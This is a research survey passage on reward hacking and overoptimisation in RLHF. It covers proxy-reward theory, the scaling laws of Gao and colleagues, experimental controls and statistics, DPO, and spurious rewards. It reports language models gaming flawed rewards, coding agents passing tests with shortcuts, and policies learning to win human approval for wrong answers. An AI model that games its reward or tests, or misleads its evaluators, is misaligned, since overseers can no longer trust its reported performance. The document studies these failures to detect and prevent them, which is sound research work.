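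The connection between error and quality can be subtler. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, describe a reward that is correct on average at every level of quality, but noisy only for middling answers, those within one standard deviation of the mean. The noise has twice the spread of the quality itself. To score 8 honestly, an answer has to be eight standard deviations better than average. A middling answer can get there with an error of about four standard deviations, which is far likelier. However strict the selection, the chosen answers end up at most one standard deviation above average. (The paper puts the limit at exactly average, but very strict selection favours the top of the middling range.)

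### Errors too large for a KL penalty

Kwa and colleagues focus mainly on errors that are occasionally enormous. Such errors have a heavy-tailed distribution, which means the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. Financial returns are a familiar example of this kind of distribution.

Suppose the reward model overrates one answer in a billion by at least 1,000 points. A policy that gives such an answer once in every thousand responses gains about 1 point of mean reward, and its KL divergence from the original policy is only 0.013 nats. If the model instead overrates one answer in 10^18 by at least a million points, giving such an answer once in a million responses raises mean reward by the same amount, with a KL divergence of less than 0.00003 nats. In both cases, the quality of the policy's other answers stays the same.

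Kwa and colleagues proved that for any heavy-tailed reward, some policy has a mean reward as high as you like and a KL divergence as close to zero as you like. If true quality is light-tailed, a policy with so small a KL divergence can't improve it much. Increasing the penalty weight λ doesn't rule such policies out, because a policy can make the penalty smaller still by giving rarer and more extreme answers. If the errors are instead light-tailed and independent of quality, quality rises without limit as λ approaches zero, provided that quality has no upper limit.

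The theorem proves that bad policies exist, but not that training would find them. An algorithm that samples 64 answers to a prompt is very unlikely ever to sample a one-in-a-billion answer. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and KL divergence would both grow, in which case quality might still improve.

They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The smaller model's scores on 30,000 sequences of random tokens were roughly normally distributed, as were the larger model's scores on 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model. The larger model's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. An automated search for high-scoring text found little worth exploiting. Using the best text it found in 1% of answers would increase the KL divergence by about 13 nats and the mean reward by less than 0.03. The search covered a tiny part of the possible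 texts, so it could have missed rare extremes, but it found no sign of heavy tails in these reward models.

A bounded reward, such as *DAPO*'s +1 or −1 for a final answer, can't produce an enormous error. Extreme rewards seem likelier to come from a sum with no upper limit, like the step scores that gave one padded solution 146 points.

If reward models are light-tailed, independent errors shouldn't have caused the fall that OpenAI observed. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors depended on quality, but they say OpenAI's reward models may instead have had heavier tails than the open ones. They conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has.

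### Whether any proxy is safe to optimise

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), Skalse, Howe and colleagues asked whether a proxy could be safe no matter how training proceeds. They call a proxy hackable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from the true reward. With an unhackable proxy, switching to a policy with higher proxy reward never lowers the true reward.

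"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important. If the robot simply chooses which rooms to clean, a proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable. Counting only the attic makes the proxy hackable, because it then ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms.

The first proxy also fails if the robot can act at random. Cleaning the attic half the time and otherwise doing nothing earns 0.5 from both the proxy and the true reward. Always cleaning the kitchen earns 0 from the proxy and 1 from the true reward. The proxy therefore gives the worse policy a higher score.

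Skalse and colleagues proved that this happens in general. Apart from rewards that give every policy the same value, a proxy is unhackable over all stochastic policies only if it ranks them exactly as the true reward does. The result still holds when the set is limited to policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy, or to nearly deterministic ones.

Language models sample their answers, so the theorem applies to them, and the standard it sets is demanding. For example, a reward model might score three answers 0, 1 and 3 when their true quality is 0, 1 and 2. It ranks every pair correctly. But a policy that gives the best answer 40% of the time and the worst 60% has a mean score of 1.2 and a mean quality of 0.8, while a policy that always gives the middle answer gets 1 for both. The first policy scores higher even though its answers are worse on average.

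For a finite set of policies, such as ten saved checkpoints from a run, there is always some unhackable proxy that isn't just a copy of the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a condition in this second theorem. The vectors that record how often each policy takes each action must not all lie on one line. The theorem guarantees only that such a proxy exists, so it gives no reason to think that a particular reward model is one.

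In practice, the first theorem rules out little more than certainty that a proxy can't be hacked. A proxy counts as hackable if it reverses the true reward's ranking of a single pair of policies, even if training would never come near either one. The definition also counts policies that are excellent but score badly on the proxy, which training on the proxy is unlikely to find. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable proxy is far from certain to lead to hacking.

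### Proxies that are right about familiar answers

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, set a more realistic requirement, that a proxy correlate with the true reward on the behaviour of a base policy, which in RLHF is the reference model. Under their definition, reward hacking occurs if optimising the proxy produces a policy with lower true reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues. A proxy that meets the requirement can still have serious errors. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) note in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* that the two rewards may differ by any amount on behaviour the reference policy never produces.

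In the three-answer example, the correlation between reward and correctness before training is 0.84, which most people would consider strong. Under this definition, there is no hacking at λ = 1, where accuracy has risen from 60% to 73%, but there is at λ = 0.5, where accuracy is below 60%. The definition can apply late, so Rentschler and Roberts's policy could have lost most of its early gain on GSM8K before it counted as hacking.

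Laidlaw and colleagues also proved a lower limit on the change in true reward. Writing ρ for the correlation and SD for the standard deviation under the reference model, it is

true gain / SD(truth) ≥ (1/ρ) × [proxy gain / SD(proxy) − √((1 − ρ²) × χ²)]

Here χ² is another measure of drift. It averages the ratio of policy probability to reference probability over the policy's answers, then subtracts 1. KL divergence averages the logarithm of the same ratio, so it rises much less when a rare answer becomes common. The result applies only if every answer the policy can give has nonzero probability under the reference model.

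In the three-answer example, the limit is close to the actual change in accuracy. At λ = 1 it guarantees that accuracy rises by at least 12 percentage points, and the actual rise is 13. At λ = 0.5 it allows a fall of up to 10 points, and accuracy falls by 10. As λ drops from 1 to 0.5, χ² grows from 0.8 to 20, while KL divergence grows only from 0.21 to 1.55 nats.

The theorem is much less useful for long answers. χ² is always at least e^KL − 1, so a policy that has drifted by 10 nats has a χ² of at least 22,000. With a correlation of 0.84, the proxy reward would have to rise by more than 80 standard deviations before the theorem guaranteed any improvement. The policy may well have improved even if the proxy reward rose by less than that.

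Penalising χ² worked better in experiments than the guarantee would suggest. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a language model on a small reward model and treated a larger one's scores as the true reward. Without a penalty, true reward fell from 16.37 to 9.16. With the best coefficient for each penalty, it rose to 16.81 under KL and 16.94 under χ². Both penalties prevented hacking, and the difference between them was smaller than the variation among the KL runs.

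A penalty can compare the policies' choices or the situations those choices lead to. The distinction doesn't matter for single answers, but it can matter for agents that use tools or hold long conversations. A small change in one choice may lead such an agent into situations the reference policy rarely reached. Laidlaw and colleagues proved that in these settings, a penalty on the choices alone can't guarantee an improvement in true reward.

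## Choosing a true measure and ruling out other causes

The three-answer example came with an answer key, so its accuracy figures were exact. In a real run, the experimenter has to measure accuracy, and a drop may have causes other than the reward. The measurement may be wrong, or training may have damaged the policy in a way unrelated to the reward. Telling these causes apart takes a large enough test set and some extra runs, which are much easier to plan before training.

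### What to measure against

The policy never trains on the true measure, so it can inflate its score on that measure only if the tricks that raise the reward happen to raise that score too. This risk is greatest when the reward and the true measure are similar.

| True measure | Cost | What it misses | Could the policy come to fool it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match with a known answer | Almost nothing, once there is an answer key | Bad reasoning behind a right answer, and right answers in an unexpected form | Hardly, apart from lucky guesses and memorised answers |
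| Hidden tests for code | The work of writing good tests | Errors that no test covers | Sometimes, with shortcuts that pass the hidden tests as well |
| Gold reward model | One model call per answer | Anything people care about that it doesn't score | Not within the experiment, because its score counts as the truth |
| Second reward model | Training another model | Biases that both reward models share | Yes, through those biases |
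| Language-model judge | One model call per answer | Errors it can't spot without the right answer | Yes, especially if the reward also comes from a judge |
| People | Minutes of paid work per answer | Errors that take longer to find than the time allowed | Yes |

Exact match is the best choice wherever the task allows it, but its mistakes are mostly rejections of correct answers. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three widely used programs for checking mathematics answers. More than 99% of the answers that passed were correct, but the programs rejected about 14% of correct answers, for instance because an answer read "3 hours" and the key "180 minutes". These rejections distort comparisons between checkpoints mainly when their rate changes. For example, if a policy stays right 70% of the time but the checker accepts 86% of its correct answers instead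 of 92%, measured accuracy falls from 64% to 60%.

A language-model judge that has the answer key can fix most of this. GPT-4o, comparing answers with the key, agreed almost perfectly with human markers on 1,000 examples. Smaller judges did worse when Huang and colleagues used them as the reward. Judges with extra training in checking answers were more accurate on a fixed set, but policies hacked them more easily. Empty characters or garbled text could fool every judge that wrote out its reasoning, while judges that gave only a verdict were more robust. Before using a judge as the true measure, researchers can test it on such nonsense answers.

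*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gives coding agents tests of individual features, holds back tests that combine those features, and measures reward hacking as the gap between the two pass rates. *Countdown-Code* (2026) cautions that passing the visible tests and failing the hidden ones isn't by itself evidence of hacking. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) checked by hand how the coding agent Claude Code solved 145 programming problems. Six solutions passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one, and two of those six were honest attempts. Another three passed every test, visible and hidden, with shortcuts that didn't solve the general problem. Hidden tests therefore give a fair estimate of how many programs work, but they don't reliably show how many exploit the tests. An experiment on reward hacking needs both numbers, so it should also look for the exploit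 directly.

Using a gold reward model in place of human judges makes it easy to repeat an experiment many times. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* used each of ten reward models in turn as the gold model for the other nine, which gave 90 pairings. However, all ten started from the same Llama model, so the experiment couldn't reveal any flaw they all inherited from it.

### When people approve of wrong answers

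*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested human approval, which seems the natural true measure when there is no answer key, on two tasks that do have one. In the first, a policy built on Llama-2-7B answered a question about a long story by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. One reward model had learned from people's verdicts on such arguments, and another from general preferences collected on the website Chatbot Arena. In the second task, a policy built on Deepseek-Coder-7B wrote programs. Each problem had 34 tests on average, and the policy earned a reward for passing the two easiest, which roughly matched what human evaluators wrote themselves when checking a program.

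People then judged answers from before and after PPO training without knowing which were which. The 35 evaluators on the story task had three minutes per question and could read the story. On the programming task, 10 students had ten minutes per program and could run it. Training barely changed correctness but raised approval, and the evaluators accepted many more wrong answers.

| Task and reward | Change in approval (points) | Wrong answers accepted, before | Wrong answers accepted, after |
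|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, general reward model | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Stories, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The last two columns cover only questions the policy got wrong both before and after training. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they hadn't become careless. Some wrong programs passed every test the evaluator thought of.

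Other researchers later found that the published code cut the stories, which average about 5,000 tokens, to 482 tokens each. GPT-4o estimated that the policy lacked the information it needed on almost 90% of the questions. The reward models' input didn't include the story. Because the policy could rarely work out the right answer and the reward model couldn't identify it, training could improve little except how persuasive the argument sounded.

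These researchers reran the story task with the general reward model. With the original code, reward again rose while accuracy slipped. They then switched to Llama 3.1, which can process whole stories, gave the full text to both the policy and the reward model, and had the policy reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the new model and prompts but truncated the stories again, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell.

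Wen's team replied that they had deliberately withheld the story from the reward model to imitate evaluators who don't have time to check a long text, and that common RL software also truncates long inputs. They still regard the deception as unintended because they never explicitly prompted for it or rewarded it.

The rerun seriously weakens the story task as evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people. It didn't cover the programming task, where the code truncated about a third of the problem statements, so the effect of truncation there is unclear. It also didn't repeat the human evaluations, which still matter for choosing a true measure because, however artificial the training was, careful people approved a policy's answers more often when they were hardly more accurate. An experimenter who must rely on human evaluators can mix in questions with known answers and track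 how often they accept a wrong one.

### How large a fall has to be

Even a perfect answer key leaves some uncertainty, because a different set of questions would have given a different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error, the typical size of this chance variation, for a policy that answers a share p of n questions correctly:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

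At 60% accuracy on 500 questions, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 500), or 2.2 percentage points. The squares of the standard errors add when two independent evaluations are compared, so the difference in accuracy has a standard error of 3.1 points. To be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, the difference must exceed 1.96 times that, or about 6 points. On GSM8K's 1,319 test questions, the same calculation gives about 4 points.

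An experiment would still miss a real fall of exactly that size about half the time. To have an 80% chance of being detected, a fall has to be about 2.8 standard errors, which is nearly 9 points on 500 questions.

Asking both checkpoints the same questions cancels out most of the luck in which questions were chosen, because a hard set lowers both scores. Suppose an early checkpoint gets 300 of 500 questions right and a later one gets 280, a fall of 4 points. If each checkpoint had a separate set of questions, that fall is only 1.3 standard errors. If they had the same set, only the questions that one got right and the other got wrong affect the comparison. If the later checkpoint lost 50 questions and gained 30, the standard error is 1.8 points, and the fall is statistically significant at 2.2 standard errors. If it lost 120 and gained 100, the same fall could easily be chance.

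*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives a rule of thumb, based on many pairs of models, that the standard error of the difference between two models' scores on the same questions is about as large as that of one model's score. At 60% accuracy, the difference then needs to be about 4.3 points on 500 questions, or 2.6 points on GSM8K, to be statistically significant.

Much of the remaining noise comes from the policy, which may answer the same question correctly once and wrongly the next time. Averaging several answers per question reduces this noise. Wang compared two training runs on 500 programming tasks, and the difference between them grew from 1.7 to 3.5 standard errors after averaging over five neighbouring checkpoints. Averaging over checkpoints works for a slow decline but would blur a sudden one like the collapse on GSM8K. For a sudden decline, it is better to draw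 more answers from each checkpoint. Ten answers to each of 500 questions are not 5,000 independent results, so the answers to each question have to be averaged before calculating the standard error. *evalci* (2026), a free Python library, does these calculations. Miller advises against reducing noise by making the policy's answers less random, since this changes the behaviour under study.

None of these formulas accounts for randomness in training. They can show that one checkpoint is worse than another, but a second run with a different random seed might have gone differently. A claim about a reward therefore needs several runs per condition, so that the difference between conditions can be compared with the variation between runs.

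### Other reasons for a fall in accuracy

Accuracy may fall because answers get cut off. If training makes answers longer, more of them reach the evaluation's length limit before reaching a conclusion, and the checker marks them wrong. In the rerun of the story task, accuracy dipped over the first 75 steps while more answers were incomplete, then recovered. Researchers can test for this by logging the share of answers that reach the limit and evaluating again with a higher limit. If accuracy recovers, the policy still has the skill, although a reward that favours length may have made the answers too long.

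The program that extracts the final answer can also fail, for example when the policy stops putting it in the expected box. Marking a sample of the "wrong" answers by hand will show this. The starting model needs the same check. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting accuracies in seven popular RL papers with official or standardised results, and found that most papers had substantially understated them, probably because of unsuitable prompts, answer extraction or length limits. In several cases the trained model was less accurate than the starting model when the latter was measured properly. Understating the starting accuracy can hide reward hacking. A model that is right 70% of the time but scores 50% because of its formatting could learn the format, lose 10 points of real accuracy, and appear to have gained 10.

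Forgetting is a likely explanation when the true measure tests a skill that the training prompts don't use, as Codeforces did in DeepSeek's run on helpfulness. Testing on new questions of the same kind as the training prompts helps to separate forgetting from reward hacking. A run on the same prompts with a sound reward also helps, because it should cause similar forgetting.

A policy can also lose variety and give nearly the same answer to everything. The starting model released with the story task chose option B on 88.5% of questions. After training, the policies in the rerun of the original code gave the same letter about 98% of the time. On a balanced two-option test, that alone brings accuracy to about 50%. Counting how often the policy chooses each option is enough to detect this. For open-ended questions, one can sample 16 answers to each and record how many questions get at least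 one right answer. If that number falls while ordinary accuracy holds steady, the policy is losing variety before it loses accuracy.

The simplest test for a bug is to run the whole evaluation twice on the untrained model. The two scores should differ only by sampling noise and should match the model's known accuracy. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a null test of this sort, with two samples from the same model. Running a few hand-marked right and wrong answers through the checker tests the scoring code.

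### Control runs

These checks can rule out particular explanations, but nobody can list every way a training run might go wrong. Control runs address the remaining causes by changing only the reward and keeping the starting model, prompts, number of steps, KL coefficient and set of random seeds the same.

The most important control removes the flaw from the reward and changes nothing else. If the flawed reward gives points for a phrase, the control omits those points. If accuracy falls only when the flaw is present, and this holds across several seeds, the flaw is the cause. The two runs may drift at different speeds, so it helps to compare them at equal KL divergence as well as at equal step counts.

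A run with the true measure as the reward shows whether the policy can learn the task at all in this set-up. It needs separate questions for training and testing, or the measure is no longer independent. When Wen and colleagues ran this control, correctness rose, and the evaluators' acceptance of wrong answers increased much less than under the flawed rewards. That supports their view that the flawed rewards made the policy more misleading. But if the run used the same shortened stories, correctness rose even though most of the text was missing, so a rise alone doesn't show that the inputs are complete. A gain far below what similar models achieve is a reason to inspect them.

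The third control uses random rewards. With GRPO, a good way to do this is to shuffle the flawed reward's scores among the answers in each group. The advantages keep the same sizes but no longer depend on what an answer contains, so any change in accuracy must come from the training procedure or from chance.

### What random rewards did to Qwen

Random rewards can raise a model's accuracy, though one would expect them to leave it unchanged or slowly damage it. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an Alibaba model specialised in mathematics, and gave each answer a reward of 1 or 0 by coin toss. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose by 21.4 points from 49.4%. Rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1 points, and rewarding answers that matched a chosen wrong one raised it by 24.1. Similar rewards did little for Llama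 and OLMo models, or made them worse.

Coin-toss rewards give every answer an average advantage of zero, so the gain can't come from the rewards. Shao and colleagues trace it to clipping. Once a token's probability has moved outside the clipping limits, random rewards on average push it back towards them. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a token with a probability of 0.85. Clipping at 20% either way sets limits of 0.68 and 1.02. Because no probability can exceed 1, the token can be pushed back up from below the lower limit but never back down from above the upper one. The policy therefore does more of what it already does often.

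In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one such habit was writing Python code while solving a problem, although the model couldn't run it. The share of answers with code rose from 65% to over 90%, and those answers were right more often than the others. When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, random rewards no longer gave a consistent gain, though individual runs rose or fell by chance. Making the untrained model begin its answers with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy to 64.4%.

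Wu and colleagues think Qwen was mainly recalling problems it had seen before. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. Qwen completed none of the problems in a set released after the model. They then trained it on newly generated arithmetic, which it couldn't have memorised. Correct rewards steadily improved its performance, random ones gave unstable results with no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly destroyed performance.

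*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also argues that such rewards activate memorised answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) used training data that its authors believe Qwen hadn't seen. It says clipped training on random rewards mainly changes entropy, which is how widely the policy spreads its probability over possible answers. The mechanism is still disputed, but the coin tosses don't teach the model mathematics under any of these explanations. Shao and colleagues likewise warn in their 2026 revision that gains on Qwen may not reflect a real improvement in ability.

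Accuracy gains that random rewards would also produce can hide the damage from reward hacking. Suppose a flawed reward raises Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy by 10 points, which makes the flaw look harmless. If random rewards raise accuracy by 21 points in the same set-up, the flawed reward did 11 points worse than a reward that carries no information. Repeating the experiment on a model from another family and testing on newly generated questions both reduce the risk of mistaking a harmful reward for a harmless one.

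### What to log during training

Taking a few other measurements at every evaluation, including in the control runs, makes it much easier to find an exploit, because final accuracy doesn't show how the policy reached it.

The correlation between reward and answer length shows whether longer answers tend to get higher rewards. *Extended Practice*, a chapter by walkinglabs in an online RL course, suggests a warning when it exceeds 0.7. The correlation is most informative among answers to the same prompt, because some questions need longer answers than others. A high correlation doesn't prove that the reward is wrong, since the longer answers may be better. A low correlation can also be misleading, because length varies little once the policy makes every answer as long as possible. Plotting average length separately makes this case visible.

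The share of distinct n-grams measures repetition. For n = 4, it is the number of different four-word sequences divided by the total number, and walkinglabs suggests a warning below 0.5. The share falls when answers turn into templates, but it also tends to fall as the amount of text grows, so each checkpoint should contribute the same number of words. A small cue barely affects it, because one extra word in a 200-word answer changes at most 4 of the 197 four-word sequences.

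KL divergence is mainly useful for comparing runs at the same distance from the reference model. It can't show whether answers are improving, since a policy trained on random rewards drifts too. A sudden jump in KL is a good reason to save a checkpoint and read some answers.

Cue frequency, the share of answers that contain the feature the flaw rewards, is the most direct evidence that the policy has found a known flaw. The starting frequency and the frequency in the control without the flaw serve as baselines. A rise alone doesn't prove harm, since correct answers may also contain the cue. Recording accuracy separately for answers with and without the cue helps show whether the cue and accuracy have become linked. Cue frequency can't detect an exploit that nobody has thought of.

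For those, someone has to read the answers. It's best to start with the highest-scoring ones, because a working exploit will end up there. High-scoring answers that the true measure marks wrong are even more revealing. A random sample shows how typical those answers are. The reader shouldn't know which run an answer came from, and should have the answer key, because Wen's evaluators didn't have one and accepted most of the trained policy's wrong answers about the stories.

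## Using a large reward model as the truth and a small one as the proxy

The easiest way to build a flawed reward is to make the reward model too small or to train it on too little data. Gao, Schulman and Hilton did this using a larger reward model in place of human judges. They trained the small model on the large model's choices, trained the policy on the small model's scores, and used the large model's scores to check whether the answers were getting better.

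Experimenters usually make this gold reward model much larger than the proxy. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), an open replication, explains that the size difference imitates real RLHF, where human preferences are too complex for the reward model to capture.

### The procedure

Gao and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-3 models throughout, with the same kinds of prompts as InstructGPT. The experiment went as follows.

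1. They took the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT work as the gold model.
2. The policy wrote pairs of answers to the same prompts, and the gold model scored them. The answer with the higher score always counted as the preferred one. This gave 100,000 labelled pairs, of which they held back 10% for testing the proxies.
3. They trained proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the other 90,000 pairs.
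4. They optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against the proxies, either by PPO with no KL penalty or by best-of-n, with n as high as 60,000.
5. They scored the resulting answers with both the proxy and the gold model.

To put the scores on a common scale, they shifted each model's scores to average 0 on the starting policy's answers and scaled the gold scores to a standard deviation of 1. A gold score of 1.2 is therefore 1.2 standard deviations above the starting average. They also had to rescale the proxy scores, because the proxies' training labels recorded only which answer won, not by how much. They made all these adjustments after the experiments.

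One example in the paper uses a 12-million-parameter proxy to choose among answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 answers, the one with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", which scored 0.23 on the proxy and 0.48 on the gold model. Among 100, the top answer was a rambling one about a tornado, which scored 0.90 on the proxy and −0.34 on the gold model. Among 30,000, the top answer was about a pothole, and the gold score rose to 0.55. Scores on single questions are this erratic, and a smooth curve appears only after averaging over many questions.

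### Two laws for the rise and fall

Gao and colleagues found that simple formulas fit the average gold score R if distance is measured by d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

RL: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are constants fitted to the curves, with different values for each method and proxy. Roughly, α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how soon the improvement stops. This β is unrelated to the KL coefficient, λ.

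R peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/2β and its height is α²/4β. (A caption in the paper mislabels this distance, α/2β, as the maximum score.) For RL the slope is α − β log d − β, which is zero when log d = α/β − 1. The peak is therefore at d = exp(α/β − 1), and its height is β times that distance.

Suppose best-of-n has α = 1 and β = 0.2, while RL has α = 0.6 and β = 0.2. These numbers are invented, but they give curves with the general pattern that Gao and colleagues observed.

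| KL divergence (nats) | d | Gold score, best-of-n | Gold score, RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 6.25 | 2.5 | 1.25 (peak) | 1.04 |
| 10 | 3.16 | 1.16 | 1.17 |
| 54.6 | 7.39 | out of reach | 1.48 (peak) |
| 200 | 14.1 | out of reach | 0.99 |
| 403 | 20.1 | out of reach | 0 |

With best-of-n, the gold score peaks here at an n of about 1,400. Raising n to 60,000 lowers the score by only 0.09, and bringing it back to 0 would take around 200 billion answers per prompt. RL is probably a better way to produce a large fall, because the policy can keep drifting for as long as the run lasts.

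The RL peak is also very sensitive to β. If β were 0.15 instead of 0.2, the peak would move from 55 to 403 nats and double in height. A run that ends before its peak is therefore an unreliable basis for predicting where the peak will be.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n law using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. This was a stronger test than the RL law faced. They chose the RL law after trying several formulas, and checked it by fitting the early part of each curve and extrapolating. It can't be right very close to the start, where its slope is infinite. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy score.

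### What moves the peak

Larger proxies led to better policies. In the RL runs, α was nearly the same for every proxy size, and β fell smoothly as the proxy grew. By the peak formula, lowering β with the same α makes the gold score peak later and higher.

More training data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, proxies of every size did little better than chance, and optimising against them barely improved the gold score. Adding new comparisons helped more than repeating the same ones. Chance gives a loss of 0.693. One pass over 2,000 comparisons gave a loss of 0.686, four passes over the same 2,000 gave 0.684, and one pass over 8,000 distinct comparisons gave 0.655.

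A proxy near chance level produces no initial rise, so an experimenter who wants a rise followed by a fall needs a better one. Gao and colleagues left out two proxies with fewer than 3 million parameters because they performed close to chance.

Policy size mattered less than one might expect. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with better answers than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from training, but their gold scores peaked at nearly the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was about the same. The comparison covered only two sizes, and Gao and colleagues call the evidence very preliminary in their online summary.

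RL used far more KL than best-of-n, both to improve the answers and to overoptimise. Without a KL penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of PPO steps. The two methods looked much more alike on a plot of gold score against proxy score, though RL reached a higher peak. KL is a poor way to compare methods because a policy can change a lot in ways that affect neither score.

### The KL penalty as early stopping

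Gao and colleagues also ran PPO with several KL penalty coefficients, using a policy and a proxy of 1.2 billion parameters each. The penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL distance from the initial policy, but the gold score followed the same curve against KL in every run. A stronger penalty only made a run settle at an earlier point on that curve. Stopping an unpenalised run at the same point would have given the same gold score.

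They warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings of the training algorithm. PPO's clipping also partly restrained the runs with no KL penalty.

The penalty can still be useful despite this result. In the experiment by Laidlaw and colleagues, the true reward collapsed without a penalty and rose slightly with a well-chosen one. Early stopping would do the same. But choosing a good coefficient or stopping point requires some true measure of quality.

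Early stopping describes the penalty's effect less completely when the reference model changes during training. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compared a fixed penalty, a penalty that weakened over time, and a penalty whose reference model was periodically replaced with the current policy, as DeepSeek did every 400 steps. Weakening the penalty worked notably better than keeping it fixed, and replacing the reference model worked better still. According to the paper, each replacement keeps the policy near answers that the reward model has so far scored well and reliably, while a weaker penalty only lets the policy move further from the original model.

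### Overoptimisation without a reward model

Some training methods have no separate reward model to exploit. The best known is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains the policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. It relies on the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty. Solving that formula for the reward gives

reward = λ × log(policy probability / reference probability) + λ × log Z

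The scaling constant Z is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels out of the difference between two rewards. The reward-model loss depends only on that difference, which means that it can be written in terms of the policy's own probabilities:

loss = −log σ(λ × [log ratio for the chosen answer − log ratio for the rejected answer])

where each ratio is policy probability over reference probability. In effect, the policy is its own reward model.

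DPO still overoptimises. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, each with seven KL coefficients, and had GPT-4 compare the resulting summaries with those in the dataset. As KL divergence increased, the policies' win rate rose and then fell. With weak KL penalties, the policies performed best after only a quarter of one pass through the data. IPO was less prone to overoptimisation than DPO or SLiC.

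Gao and colleagues' RL law fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a parabola in KL. But a parabola in d, the shape of their best-of-n law, fitted them about as well. The results are stronger evidence for the general rise and fall than for the logarithm in the RL law.

The 1-billion-parameter model drifted furthest under a given penalty and started to get worse almost immediately, while the largest model held up better. In DPO, a small policy is also a small reward model, and Gao and colleagues at OpenAI found that a small proxy made overoptimisation worse. The result is therefore compatible with the weak effect of policy size in their experiments.

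Rafailov and colleagues think the cause may differ from the one in ordinary RLHF, because very different policies can minimize DPO's loss. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C. One person preferred A to B, another preferred B to A, and nobody evaluated C. If the reference model gives A and B equal probabilities, the loss is at its minimum whenever the policy also gives them equal probabilities. These could be 50% each, with 0% for C, or 1% each, with 98% for C. The data therefore doesn't prevent the policy from answering C almost every time, even though C may be terrible. In a small artificial task with a single preference pair, all three methods moved probability to sequences outside the data.

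### Repeating the experiment with newer models

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, repeated the basic experiment at a scale a university can afford. Their gold model had 7 billion parameters, their proxies 70 or 160 million, and their policy 410 million. After one round of training, the gold score fell steeply once the policy had drifted more than about 200 nats, and became negative.

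They then tried a remedy that Gao and colleagues had analysed only on paper, which is to collect new labels and train a new proxy several times along the way. If the policy covers a distance d in k equal rounds, and α and β stay the same, adding up the RL law over the rounds gives

R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

A second round adds 0.69βd, while a fourth adds only 0.29βd. This roughly matches the experiment, where most methods improved little after three rounds. But the formula assumes that each round continues from the previous round's policy, which was the worst way to start a round in the experiment. Policies that had already overoptimised rarely recovered. The best results came from restarting from the reference model each round and training the new proxy on all the comparisons so far. The formula probably fails here because it assumes short rounds, and Wolf and colleagues ran theirs well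 past the peak.

Gao and colleagues had found no clean law for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained Qwen3 proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on M comparisons, where M ranged from 600 to 300,000. The highest gold score they could reach grew like √log M. If it were strictly proportional, the 500-fold increase from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise the peak by only 40%.

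Their theory explains this by treating the possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution of quality with standard deviation s. M comparisons can involve at most 2M answers, so the most the data can do is identify the best of those. The expected maximum of 2M normal draws is at most s√(2 log 2M). Drift sets a second limit of s√(2 × KL), and the gain can't exceed the smaller of the two. The useful amount of KL therefore grows only with log M. These limits bound the best possible gain but don't predict how far quality falls if the policy drifts further.

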